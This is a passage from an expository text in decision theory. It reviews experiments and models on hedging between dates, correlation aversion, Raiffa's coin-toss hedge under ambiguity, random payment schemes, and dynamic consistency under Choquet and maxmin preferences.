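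In *A Stream of Prospects or a Prospect of Streams*, Andreoni, Feldman and Sprenger (2017) tested Epper and Fehr-Duda's idea on 144 students. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure $10 in a week and an even chance of $20 in a week, and an independent 90% chance of $19 in four weeks is then added to both options. She should remain indifferent if she weighs each date separately, but will generally prefer one option if she weighs whole streams of payments.

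Andreoni and colleagues used the students' choices between ordinary lotteries to predict that 70% would change their answers in a particular direction if they considered each stream as a whole. Answers changed in about half of cases, but the direction matched the prediction no more often than it would by chance. About half of the answers also changed in questions where the theory predicted almost no changes. They conclude that people mostly judge each date's risk separately, with a lot of error.

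The students moved toward the risky option about as often as away from it, which also counts against hedging by a cautious Choquet agent. The added payment is comonotonic with the sure $10 but not with the chance of $20, so under a convex capacity it can only make the risky option more attractive.

This result is hard to reconcile with the token experiments. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that judging each date separately cannot explain the 2012 data. Another possible explanation is that people ignore whatever two options have in common, but they rejected this after further tests.

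Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2018), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from choices among payments that depended on both the state and the date. They found broad support for the idea that people rank the streams they could get in one state without regard to the other states, but little support for the corresponding idea about dates. People who add up over dates first, as in Choquet expected discounted utility, would produce this pattern, but so would people who dislike variable totals.

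### Measuring attitudes to correlation

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016) studied correlation more directly, and with unusually high stakes, in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*. In autumn 2009, a representative sample of 413 Danish adults each made 40 choices between two lotteries. The first paid a large amount at one date and a small amount at the other. The second paid either the large amount at both dates or the small amount at both. The large amounts ranged from 2,000 to 4,500 kroner and the small ones from 50 to 250. The dates were between two weeks and a year apart.

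The Danes disliked correlation on average. For example, a lottery with equal chances of paying 3,850 kroner at both dates or 100 kroner at both has an expected total of 3,950 kroner. The estimates imply that a typical subject would give up 1,522 kroner of this total to avoid the risk, and that her dislike of correlation accounts for 612 of the 1,522.

A statistical model predicted that only about 5% of the people in the sample were neutral towards correlation or sought it. Such predictions usually vary less from person to person than people's actual attitudes do.

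Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured each person's attitudes and found far more variety. They offered 256 students in Rotterdam a lottery that paid €5 or €10, with equal chances, at each of two dates. The second payment was the same as the first, the opposite of it, or independent of it. For each version, the students made a series of choices that revealed which sum today they considered as good as the lottery. They earned €18.80 on average.

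The difference in value between opposite and matching payments averaged 6% to 8% of the value of independent payments. The percentages below cover three pairs of dates.

| Comparison | Averse to correlation | Neutral | Seeking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent or matching payments | 31–38% | 40–43% | 21–27% |
| Opposite or independent payments | 31–39% | 31–46% | 21–31% |

Fewer students sought correlation consistently. Between 12% and 17% did so for at least two of the three pairs of dates.

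An independent lottery is an even mixture of the matching and opposite lotteries, so its expected utility is halfway between theirs. An expected-utility maximizer who prefers independent to matching payments must therefore also prefer opposite to independent ones. Yet 58% to 68% of the students had different attitudes in the two comparisons. Rohde and Yu note that a Choquet-like agent who weights probabilities by rank can behave this way.

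Errors can also produce this pattern. If a student states too high a value for the independent lottery, she will seem averse to correlation in the first comparison and fond of it in the second. Of the 251 students in the analysis, 48 were consistently averse in one comparison and seeking in the other, and only 12 were consistently averse in both. The list of choices also went up in steps of €1, about the size of the average difference Rohde and Yu were trying to measure, so a student whose answer was off by one row could easily end up in the wrong category.

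Asking people to choose directly doesn't give a much clearer answer. Rohde and Yu report that subjects in a 2019 experiment by Sebastian Ebert and Gijs van de Kuilen chose the negatively correlated option in 1.92 of 3 choices on average, compared with the 1.5 expected from random answers.

### Money, trust and life outside the laboratory

These experiments pay people money, but the theories are about consumption. *Risk preferences may be time preferences*, another comment on the 2012 experiment, argues that Andreoni and Sprenger confused money with consumption, and that their results fit discounted expected utility after all. Someone who can save and borrow will want to diversify, because separate draws make the present value of her income less variable.

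But when the payments are certain, such a person should put every token on the later date if waiting earns more than a loan costs. Cheung's students left 41 of their 100 tokens on the earlier date when waiting five weeks would have earned them about 5%, so many evidently did not treat the task as an investment. Rohde and Yu add that their results were similar when the payments were 23 weeks apart, although moving money over that long a period is harder.

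A difference of €5 hardly affects anyone's lifetime consumption, so students who care about correlation at that scale are probably judging the payments in isolation. Their answers may therefore be weak evidence of how they would treat two uncertain salaries. The Danish results are more informative on this point because several thousand kroner is a noticeable sum for most people.

Students' doubts about being paid could undermine the comparison between one draw and two. If a student thinks that either cheque might not arrive, independently of the other, the two payments are no longer comonotonic even with one draw, and splitting money between them becomes a hedge again. Doubting only the later cheque would not create a hedge, because with one draw the later payment could then arrive only if the earlier one did, but it would make her look more impatient than she is. To reduce such doubts, Andreoni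 and Sprenger had students address their own envelopes, gave them a professor's business card, and sent at least $5 at each date. All 80 students said they expected to be paid, as did all 63 in Cheung's version.

### A design for testing comonotonic stationarity

Andreoni and Sprenger, Cheung, Andersen and colleagues, and Rohde and Yu all told their subjects the odds, so their results cannot show whether unknown probabilities lead people to hedge between dates. Bastianello and Faro left testing comonotonic stationarity to future work.

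An experiment could test hedging between dates with an urn of red and black balls in an unknown ratio. The experimenter draws a ball at the end of the session, before any payment arrives. Each subject first states the sure payment in one month that she values as much as a bet paying €20 in one month if the ball is red. The experimenter then moves both the bet and the sure payment to two months from now, adds another payment at one month, and asks again what sure payment she values as much as the bet.

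The table shows the answers, in euros, that different agents would give. The figures leave out discounting over a single month, and every agent except the last has linear utility.

| Agent | No insertion | €10 if red | €10 if black | Sure €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one half | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weights of 0.4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Weights of 0.6 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Probabilities of one half, expected square root of the total | 5 | 3.3 | 10 | 8.7 |

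Comonotonic stationarity requires the same answer in the first, second and fourth columns, because the inserted payment is comonotonic with both the bet and the sure payment. It allows any answer in the third column, whereas strong stationarity still requires the same one.

The third column is also a check on whether subjects understand the task. With the bet, the total is €20 if red and €10 if black. With a sure €10, the total is €10 if red and €20 if black. So anyone who regards the colours as interchangeable and cares only about totals should answer €10, whatever their attitude to uncertainty.

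Repeating the questions with a fair coin would identify the last agent, who violates the axiom even when she knows the odds. Detecting maxmin agents who violate the axiom would require an urn with three colours and nested bets, such as a bet on red inserted before a bet on "red or black".

The experimenter should also repeat some questions unchanged. Andreoni and colleagues found changes in half of the cases where theory predicted almost none, so a changed answer is weak evidence against an axiom. The experimenter should check whether a comonotonic insertion changes answers more often than repetition does, or moves them in a consistent direction.

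Experimenters usually pay subjects for one randomly chosen question, which creates a further difficulty. A subject who bets on red in one question and on black in another may see the random choice between them as a hedge. Whether it is one can depend on whether the experimenter selects the question before or after drawing the ball.

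## Whether a coin toss hedges: the order in which uncertainty resolves

Howard Raiffa recommended hedging with a coin toss in 1961, in a comment on Ellsberg's paper. He suggested that someone who has to bet on the unknown urn should toss a fair coin, then bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. She wins with heads if the ball is red and with tails if it is black, so her chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. She therefore has no reason to pay extra for the urn with 50 balls of each colour.

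Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, sharpen the argument by reducing the number of winning balls in the known urn to 49 out of 100. The coin then offers a better chance of winning than the known urn, whichever ball is drawn from the unknown one.

But suppose the coin has just landed heads. The agent now holds a bet on red from the unknown urn. If she gives each colour a weight of 0.4 and the prize is 10, this bet is worth 4 to her. After tails she holds a bet on black, which is also worth 4. She is sure to end up with a bet worth 4, so it is hard to see why she should value the coin-chosen bet at more than 4 before the toss.

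| | Red | Black | Value of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Tails | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Average of the column | 5 | 5 | |

Raiffa averages each column first and gets 5 for both colours, which is as good as a sure 5. Someone who values each row first gets 4 for both sides of the coin, so the average is also 4.

### The same integrals in opposite orders

Write s for the colour of the ball, c for the side of the coin, v for the capacity on colours and P for the coin's probability. Schmeidler's 1989 model treats the urn as resolving first:

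V(f) = ∫ [∫ u(f(s, c)) dP(c)] dv(s).

Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, give axioms for an agent who treats the coin as resolving first:

V(f) = ∫ [∫ u(f(s, c)) dv(s)] dP(c).

Schmeidler's framework cannot represent the disagreement between the two, because his acts assign a lottery to each state of the urn. The coin-chosen bet and a plain bet on heads both give an even chance of 10 whichever colour is drawn, so they are the same act.

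The two formulas have the same structure as the two ways of valuing a stream of payments, with heads and tails in place of two dates and their probabilities in place of the discount factors. The urn-first agent adds over heads and tails before taking the Choquet expectation, while the coin-first agent takes the Choquet expectation for each side of the coin and then adds. By the earlier results, the two orders give the same value whenever the rows are comonotonic, and if the capacity is convex, the urn-first value is at least as high as the coin-first value.

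### Letting the urn choose between safe bets

The coin-chosen bet can also be described as a bet on heads if the ball is red and a bet on tails if it is black. Each of these bets has known odds and is worth 5. The ball's color, which is ambiguous, determines which one the agent holds, and the coin-first agent values the result at only 4.

The coin-first agent's uncertainty aversion therefore looks quite different from that of Schmeidler's agent. He likes to toss a coin to choose between two equally good ambiguous bets, and doesn't mind drawing from the urn to choose between two equally good safe ones. She is indifferent to the coin toss and dislikes the draw from the urn. Monet and Vergopoulos prove that a coin-first agent never gains from using ambiguous events to choose between safe acts with the same odds if and only if her capacity has a non-empty core.

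Convexity requires a stronger condition, for which they define slice-comonotonic acts. An act is slice-comonotonic if its rows are comonotonic with each other and its columns are too. In the first act below, both rows are higher on red and both columns are higher on heads. In the second, the rows are higher on different colours and the columns are higher on different sides of the coin.

| | First act: red | First act: black | Second act: red | Second act: black |
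|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Tails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Both acts give an even chance of 10 or 1 if the ball is red and an even chance of 9 or 0 if it is black. An urn-first agent with weights of 0.4 values both at 4.5 + 1 × 0.4 = 4.9. A coin-first agent values the first act at 9.4 after heads and 0.4 after tails, an average of 4.9. The same agent values the second act at 4 after heads and 4.2 after tails, an average of 4.1.

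The axiom of Monet and Vergopoulos requires this ranking in general. If two acts give the same lottery in every state of the urn and one of them is slice-comonotonic, that one must be at least as good as the other. For a coin-first agent, the axiom holds exactly when the capacity is convex.

To see that convexity is enough, let f be the slice-comonotonic act and g the other. The rows of f are comonotonic, so both orders give f the same value. An urn-first agent is indifferent between f and g. Under a convex capacity, the coin-first value of g is at most its urn-first value, so a coin-first agent cannot prefer g to f.

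For the converse, take any two events A and B that depend on the urn. Let g be a bet of 1 on A after heads and on B after tails. Let f be a bet of 1 on "A or B" after heads and on "A and B" after tails. In a state where only one of the two events occurs, each act pays with a chance of one half, and in all other states they pay the same for certain. The events in f are nested, so its rows are comonotonic, and it never pays less after heads than after tails, so its columns are too. The axiom then says that f is at least as good as g:

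½[v(A or B) + v(A and B)] ≥ ½[v(A) + v(B)],

which is convexity.

The order also affects trade. A coin-first agent would buy the coin-chosen bet only for less than 4. She would sell it short only for more than 6, because after either toss she would owe 10 on one colour, and as the seller she gives that colour a weight of 0.6. At prices between 4 and 6 she would not trade. An urn-first agent would buy at any price below 5 and sell at any price above 5.

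### Arguments for each order

The reason for adding up over dates first does not carry over to a coin, since only one side of it comes up.

Raiffa's side can appeal to dominance. The coin does not influence the urn, and for each colour of ball the odds are known and favourable. In the version with 49 winning balls, a person who insists on the known urn accepts a 49% chance of winning when the coin toss would give her 50% in every state of the unknown urn. Anyone who defends her choice has to deny that comparing acts state by state is the right test.

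One argument for putting the coin first is that a person who hedges by tossing a coin may not want to accept the result. Kuzmics and colleagues describe an uncertainty-averse person who, once the coin lands, has a plain bet on one colour and wants to toss again. She may keep tossing, or give up and bet on the known urn. The coin-first agent has no reason to toss again, because her value before the toss is the average of her values after it. This objection to hedging is serious when a person tosses the coin in private, but much weaker when somebody else tosses it and places the bet.

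Monet and Vergopoulos think that both orders are plausible and that the right one depends on the application. Many problems don't specify an order, which leaves the choice to the agent. They still see two advantages in putting the coin first. It lets an agent treat the coin-chosen bet as ambiguous, which seems reasonable when the outcome depends on the ball. It also makes a common way of paying experimental subjects reliable, though this convenience for experimenters isn't evidence that subjects evaluate bets this way.

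They also concede that a general theory should allow an agent to like letting the coin choose and dislike letting the urn choose. The difficulty is how to express that the coin and the urn are independent. If learning either result must leave the agent's preferences about the other unchanged, her choices cannot follow Ellsberg's pattern. A theorist who wants to keep that pattern must impose the requirement in only one direction, which amounts to choosing an order for the coin and the urn.

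A third event, the filling of the urn, can also matter. *Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) draws on models by Saito and by Ke and Zhang in which the agent acts as if an opponent were choosing the urn's contents. Suppose the urn holds two chips, each red or blue. If the opponent fills it before the toss, Raiffa's coin guarantees an even chance of winning. If he fills it afterwards, he can put in two blue chips when the coin selects red and two red chips when it selects blue, so the bet always loses. On this view, whether the coin hedges depends on whether the toss comes before or after the urn is filled, even if the draw comes last in both cases.

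A coin toss can even make things worse. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, imagine someone who knows neither Athens nor Beijing and considers two bets, one that it is at least 20°C in Athens and one that it is at least 20°C in Beijing. If a coin chooses between the bets, she still ends up with an ambiguous one, and she has two cities to think about instead of one. In their model, the agent can make an effort before the toss to narrow her set of probabilities, and then values each bet by its lowest expectation over the narrowed set.

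Suppose each bet pays 10 and is worth 4 without any thought, and that thinking about a city costs 0.5 and raises the value of its bet to 5. A single bet is then worth 4.5. With the coin, thinking about both cities gives 5 − 1 = 4, thinking about one gives 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, and thinking about neither gives 4. She would rather have either bet than the toss. (If she could wait for the coin before doing her thinking, the disadvantage would disappear.)

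Raiffa's coin has known odds. Kochov's *Ambiguity and the Value of Late Resolution of Uncertainty* shows that when both sources of uncertainty are ambiguous and agents re-evaluate at each stage, resolving the sources together can provide a hedge that is lost if one resolves earlier.

### Paying for one question at random

Paying subjects for one randomly chosen question may let them hedge in the same way as Raiffa's coin. Suppose one question offers a bet on red from either the known or the unknown urn, and another offers the same choice for black. A subject who answers "unknown" both times has Raiffa's coin-chosen bet. If she treats the urn as resolving before the question is chosen, she can hedge perfectly, and her answers will look like those of someone with no aversion to uncertainty.

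Under the coin-first order, the value of a pair of answers is the average of their separate values, so she does best by answering each question as if it were the only one. The payment scheme therefore does not distort her answers. It also does not distort them if she never thinks about the questions together.

Baillon and colleagues tested this with a known bag, which held one red and one blue chip, and an unknown bag with two chips that could each be either colour. A winning bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag gave up money to avoid uncertainty. Some subjects picked a colour and made a single choice. The others chose a bag for each colour and were paid for one of the two choices.

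The experimenters varied when chance selected the question that would count. In the Before treatment, each subject drew a sealed envelope containing that question, then made her choices, and the chips were drawn from the bags last. In the After treatment, a die selected the question after everyone had seen the drawn chips.

| Treatment | Subjects | Always chose the known bag |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 84 | 50.0% |
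| Before | 87 | 28.7% |
| After | 87 | 25.3% |

Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the uncertainty-averse subjects considered the two questions together and used the random payment as a hedge, while the other half considered them separately. Subjects who followed the actual order of events should have hedged only in the After treatment, but the difference between the Before and After treatments was not statistically significant (p = 0.73). In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that this result surprised them because they had designed the envelopes to make the order as obvious as possible.

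Two more treatments with six questions each gave similar shares, between 25% and 29%. The extra questions showed that few of the remaining subjects sought uncertainty. Most were neutral or only slightly averse, as one would expect if they were hedging.

The halving probably overstates hedging. To count as averse, subjects with a single choice had to pick the known bag once, while the others had to pick it twice, so one careless answer was enough to exclude them. If we count answers instead of people, subjects chose the known bag about 43% of the time in both the Before and After treatments, compared with 50% with a single choice. Random answers could account for some of the drop, but they cannot explain everything, since the most common pattern in both treatments was choosing the unknown bag twice, and the six-question answers were far too consistent to be random.

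In a follow-up with 215 subjects, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after the question had been selected at random. If subjects feared an opponent who could respond to that selection, their aversion should now have appeared under random payment too. Yet the share who always chose the known bag was still 11 percentage points lower with random payment than with a single choice. The evidence is weak (p = 0.093), partly because the pandemic cut the study short.

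Comonotonic additivity suggests a way around the problem. The experimenter lets each subject pick a colour first, then asks her only to choose between bets on that colour and sure payments or bets with known odds. Whatever she answers, the rows of her table are comonotonic, so a Choquet agent gains nothing from combining answers, whichever uncertainty resolves first. A subject could still toss a coin in private to pick the colour, but the follow-up found no sign that people do this.

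The remedy would not fully work for the test of comonotonic stationarity in the previous section. In the question that inserts a payment on black, a subject who takes the bet gets a higher total on red than on black, while one who takes the sure payment gets a higher total on black. A subject could therefore hedge by choosing the bet in some rows of a list and the sure payment in others, so each subject should face only one choice for that question.

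### Testing Raiffa's argument directly

Kuzmics and colleagues had each student in Santa Barbara make only one decision, which avoids the payment problem. The known urn held 49 white balls and 51 red, and the unknown urn held 100 balls that were green or yellow. Students could win $10 by betting on white, green or yellow. Some could also let a coin toss choose between green and yellow, and the monitor tossed the coin after the draws.

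Before choosing, some students watched short videos, one for each order of evaluation. The first video considers each ball colour in turn and explains that the coin wins half the time. The second considers each side of the coin in turn and explains that nobody can state the chance of winning. Students without the coin option watched versions about an imaginary coin.

| Videos | Bet on white, no coin offered | Bet on white, coin offered | Chose the coin |
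|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| First only | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Second only | not run | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

With both explanations, the share betting on white fell from 37% to 23% when the coin was on offer and rose from 45% to 58% when it was not. Kuzmics and colleagues see this as support for theories such as Schmeidler's, which rule out white when another option is better in every state but allow it otherwise. The fall is of borderline significance (p = 0.057), and the rise could easily be chance. The gap between 23% and 58% is much too large to be chance, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

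Even after the second video, which gives the case against the coin, people chose the coin 41% of the time, compared with 26% with no video. Simply hearing about an unfamiliar option may make people more willing to pick it.

Kuzmics and colleagues point out that the 23% who still bet on white don't fit the standard theories of uncertainty aversion. They also don't fit the models in which the actual order of events matters, because the coin came last. Their choice does fit the coin-first model if people can treat the coin as coming first whatever the real order, as Monet and Vergopoulos allow. In that case, an agent with weights of 0.4 values white at 4.9 and the coin at 4.

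Other experiments also found less interest in the coin than Raiffa's argument predicts. According to Baillon and colleagues, only 6 of the 35 uncertainty-averse subjects in a 2011 experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler liked to randomise. Monet and Vergopoulos report that in a 2019 experiment by Oechssler, Rau and Roomets, only a third of the uncertainty-averse subjects let a coin choose their bet, whatever order of resolution the experimenters announced. In a later experiment, Oechssler and Roomets raised the prizes on coin-chosen bets until those bets were better than a plain bet on the coin for every colour of ball. About a third of subjects still preferred the plain bet, as one would expect if they regarded the coin-chosen bet as ambiguous.

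The newest study, *Randomization preference and the reversal of order axiom* (Calford, 2026), found instead that subjects strongly preferred randomising and often chose it even when another option was plainly better. Their choices did not fit expected utility, Raiffa's argument, or the models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang.

Some people may just like to randomise. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that most of the subjects who mixed their choices did so deliberately and could give coherent reasons. Instructions strongly hinting that the researchers did not want them to mix made no difference. So a person who chooses Raiffa's coin may not be hedging. An experimenter could check by also offering a coin toss between red and black from an urn with 50 balls of each colour, where there is nothing to hedge. The experimenter would then count only the extra demand for the coin when the urn's contents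 are unknown.

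## Hedges between dates when the agent re-evaluates after news

In earlier sections, the agents who hedged between dates chose a plan at date 0 and kept to it. If an agent can change her plan as news arrives, the value of a hedge also depends on how she will judge its second half once she knows how the first half turned out.

Two conditions connect her choices before and after the news. Under consequentialism, once she learns that an event has occurred, she ranks plans only by what they will pay from then on in the states that are still possible. Dynamic consistency applies to two plans that pay the same until the news arrives. If she would find the first at least as good as the second after every possible piece of news, she must also find it at least as good before the news.

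An agent can satisfy both conditions by evaluating recursively. She starts at the last date and works backwards, using

V_t = u(c_t) + β I(V_{t+1}),

where c_t is her payment at date t and I is her rule for valuing uncertain payoffs, such as a Choquet expectation or a lowest expectation over a set of probabilities. At each date she treats everything later as a single payoff, equal to whatever the rest of the plan will be worth to her at the next date.

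### One event or two draws

With β = 0.9, the agent with weights of 0.4 valued a bet of 10 on A at date 1, followed by a bet of 10 on not A at date 2, at 9.4. If she learns at date 1 whether A has occurred, re-evaluating doesn't change this value, because nothing is uncertain after the news and she still takes only one Choquet expectation. Likewise, the solar subsidy and the tax cut still hedge each other, because one election decides both.

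Now suppose someone draws a ball from an urn at date 1, puts it back, and draws again at date 2. The agent knows only that the share of red balls is between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the rest are black. She bets 1 on red in the first draw and 1 on black in the second, and does not discount.

If the share of red is p, the expected total is p + (1 − p) = 1. This holds for every p, so at the outset a maxmin agent values the pair at 1. The total can still be 0, 1 or 2, because the bets hedge each other against the unknown share but not against chance in the draws.

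At date 1 she values the bet on black again. Seeing one ball does not narrow the range of possible shares of red, since someone certain that the share is 0.6 would still be certain after any draw. The worst share for the bet on black is 0.6, so the bet is worth 0.4 to her whichever colour was drawn. At date 0 the worst share for the bet on red is 0.4, so that bet is also worth 0.4, and the pair is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

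| Bets | Valued at the outset | Valued recursively |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then black | 1 | 0.8 |
| Red twice | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The hedge disappears because the recursive calculation uses a share of 0.4 for one draw and 0.6 for the other, although both draws come from the same urn.

If the agent plans with the first column but re-evaluates at date 1, she will change her mind. Suppose somebody will offer her 0.45 for the second bet after the first draw. At the outset she plans to refuse, because keeping both bets is worth 1 to her and selling the second would be worth only 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85. But after a first draw of either colour, she values the remaining bet at 0.4, so she sells it for 0.45.

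Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, describes three ways theorists have dealt with this conflict. Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism. Even after seeing the first ball, their agent could keep judging the bets on black and red together, and so refuse the 0.45. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. If his agent foresees the sale, she values her position at only 0.85 and would pay up to 0.15 at the outset to stop herself from selling. Others keep both conditions but fix in advance what news will arrive and when. Their agent values the pair at 0.8 from the start and plans to sell.

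### Rectangular sets of priors

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, worked out what keeping both conditions requires of a maxmin agent. Suppose she will learn whether E has occurred. Her set of probabilities is rectangular if, for any m, p and p′ in the set, the set also contains

m(E) × p(· | E) + m(not E) × p′(· | not E).

Here p(· | E) is p updated by Bayes' rule after E. The agent may combine one prior's probability of E with a second prior's probabilities given E and a third's given not E. With several rounds of news, the same must hold at every round.

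Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent who follows maxmin expected utility after every piece of news is dynamically consistent exactly when her set of priors is rectangular and she updates each prior by Bayes' rule. A rectangular set always contains a prior that combines the worst view of the news with the worst view of what follows, so taking the lowest expectation over the whole set gives the same result as taking it one stage at a time.

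The rectangular hull of a set of priors is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. For the two draws, the hull includes a prior that gives red a probability of 0.4 on the first draw and 0.6 on the second. In *The Price of Relearning*, Yanç (2026) observes more generally that a fixed but unknown quantity links events at different times, and that choosing probabilities separately at each point breaks this link. The agent knows that the urn does not change between draws, but using the hull makes her act as if it might.

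The assumption is reasonable if each draw comes from a different urn. The share in the first urn then gives no information about the second, so betting on red and then black is not a hedge, and 0.8 is the right value even at the outset. Epstein and Schneider have such settings in mind when they defend dynamic consistency. One of their examples is a quantity that moves up or down by one at each date, where the agent knows only a range for the chance of a rise.

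Their other main example is less favourable to their theory. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and the agent's priors give black any probability from 1/6 to 1/2. At date 1 she learns whether the drawn ball is yellow, and at date 2 she learns its colour. The table gives the values of several bets of 1 under the original set of priors and under its rectangular hull.

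| Bet | Original set | Rectangular hull |
|---|---|---|
| black | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| yellow | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| red or yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the hull, combining the bets on black and yellow adds only 1/9 to the sum of their separate values, down from 1/3. The agent also now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", the reverse of the typical choice. The hull allows the probability of red to be anything from 1/5 to 5/9, although she knows exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in settings like this one.

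If the agent instead learned first whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular and she would lose nothing. A set is rectangular only relative to a particular sequence of news, which is why *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the term can mislead.

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, give a starker example. An urn of 100 balls holds as many red balls as yellow ones and as many blue balls as pink ones. A bet of 1 on "blue or yellow" therefore wins with probability exactly one half. But suppose the agent first learns whether the ball comes from the red and blue balls or from the yellow and pink ones. After either answer, her chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. Under the rectangular hull, the bet is worth nothing to her even before she learns this.

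Ceron and Vergopoulos defend the hull by separating the probabilities that the evidence supports from those the agent uses to decide. She can accept that the evidence makes the bet an even chance and still use a larger set, because she wants to be cautious after the news and consistent before it. They derive the hull from axioms that combine these aims. Epstein and Schneider make a similar distinction. Still, this agent would take a sure 0.01 over a bet that she knows has exactly a one-half chance of paying 1. That is a lot to give up for consistency, and it seems more sensible for her to commit to the bet and ignore the news.

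### Updating a capacity

A Choquet agent who learns that E has occurred needs new weights for the events that are still possible. Three rules are common. For an event A inside E, they set the new weight v(A | E) to:

- v(A) / v(E), under Bayes' rule applied directly to the capacity;
- [v(A or not E) − v(not E)] / [1 − v(not E)], under the Dempster–Shafer rule;
- v(A) / [v(A) + 1 − v(A or not E)], under the Fagin–Halpern rule.

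All three reduce to Bayes' rule when v is a probability. For a convex capacity, as *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (2021) notes, the Dempster–Shafer rule amounts to maximum-likelihood updating. The agent keeps only the probabilities in the core that made the news most likely, and updates those. The Fagin–Halpern rule updates every probability in the core and assigns each event the lowest resulting probability.

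Take the earlier capacity for the three-colour urn, which gives red 1/3 and black 1/6. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent has these weights:

| Rule | Red | Black | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Fagin–Halpern | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

Only the Fagin–Halpern agent still has unallocated weight, so only she would still gain from hedging between red and black. The rules also disagree about which colour is the better bet.

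No updating rule could make this agent dynamically consistent. At the outset she prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so once she learns that it is not, both comparisons are between red and black. Dynamic consistency would then require her to prefer red because of her first preference and black because of her second. The Dempster–Shafer rule preserves only the second preference, while the other two rules preserve only the first.

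Maximum-likelihood updating can also remove caution quickly. If an urn's share of red balls is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the first two draws are one red and one black, the share that makes those draws most likely is 0.5. The agent then discards every other share and behaves as if she knew the odds. Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, constructs a case in which a maxmin agent at first prefers an urn with known odds, but switches to the ambiguous one after seeing equally balanced draws from both.

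An agent can also reverse her plans if she rebuilds her set of priors instead of updating it. In an example from Yanç, an agent gives a hypothesis a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. She then sees a signal that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Updating every prior gives a range from about 0.63 to 0.90, but she might instead update only the midpoint, from 0.5 to 0.8, and put a new range of 0.7 to 0.9 around it. A bet that pays 1 if the hypothesis is true and loses 1 otherwise has a lowest expectation of 0.26 under the first range and 0.4 under the second. If the alternative is a sure 0.3, she plans to take the sure payment but later takes the bet.

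### Which Choquet agents are consistent

The argument about the three-colour urn extends to other capacities. Let E and F be the two possible pieces of news, and let A be part of E. After E, suppose the agent values a bet of 1 on A at a, somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. Now consider a plan that pays 1 on A, nothing on the rest of E, and k on F, with k between 0 and 1. Its Choquet expectation is

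v(A) + k[v(A or F) − v(A)],

which is a straight line in k. By dynamic consistency she may replace the bet on A by a sure a after E. The plan then pays a on E and k on F. As k rises, its value grows at the rate 1 − v(E) while k is below a, and at the rate v(F) once k is above a. A straight line has only one slope, so v(E) + v(F) = 1. The slopes also give v(A or F) = v(A) + v(F).

A dynamically consistent Choquet agent must therefore have ordinary probabilities for the news itself. Her weights can be non-additive only for the uncertainty that remains after the last piece of news. The election is compatible with non-additive weights because its result is the only news. But if she has to be consistent for every possible sequence of news, the same argument applies to every choice of F, and she must be an expected-utility agent. Ceron and Vergopoulos cite Epstein and Le Breton (1993) and Sarin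 and Wakker (1998) as standard studies of this conflict.

An agent could instead take a new Choquet expectation at each stage, as in the recursive formula. She would be consistent, but her values at the outset would no longer be Choquet expectations over complete descriptions of the draws, and even comonotonic payoffs could hedge each other.

Suppose she gives red and black a weight of 0.4 each on both draws. Bet X pays 1 if both balls are red. Bet Y pays 1 if the first ball is black or both are red. Y pays whenever X does, so the bets are comonotonic.

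| Bet | Value after red | Value after black | Value at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Y | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| X + Y | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 |

Together the bets are worth 0.08 more than the sum of their separate values. A red ball in the first draw raises the value of X at date 1 and lowers the value of Y, even though their final payoffs never move in opposite directions. If she saw both balls at once and took a single Choquet expectation, the gain would be zero. To rule out a hedge for a recursive agent, both the final payoffs and their values after each piece of news must be comonotonic.

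### Early or late news

Some people want to know the result of a bet as soon as possible, even when they can't act on it. Strzalecki asks which recursive agents don't care when they find out. His agents dislike uncertainty and use the same rule I at every date. Each date has its own source of uncertainty, like a new Ellsberg urn, so the agent learns nothing about one source from another.

Suppose a bet f pays at date 2, and the agent also receives a sure x at date 1. If she learns the result of the bet at date 1, her position at that date is worth x + βf, and before the news she values this at I(x + βf). If she learns it only at date 2, her position at date 1 is worth x + βI(f), whatever happens. She is indifferent between early and late news if

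I(x + βf) = x + βI(f)

for all x and f. This is the equation that stationarity for sure insertions produced in earlier sections. Strzalecki proves that among his agents only those who follow maxmin expected utility satisfy it. They include Choquet agents with convex capacities. A Choquet agent who likes uncertainty satisfies the equation as well, but he excludes her by assumption.

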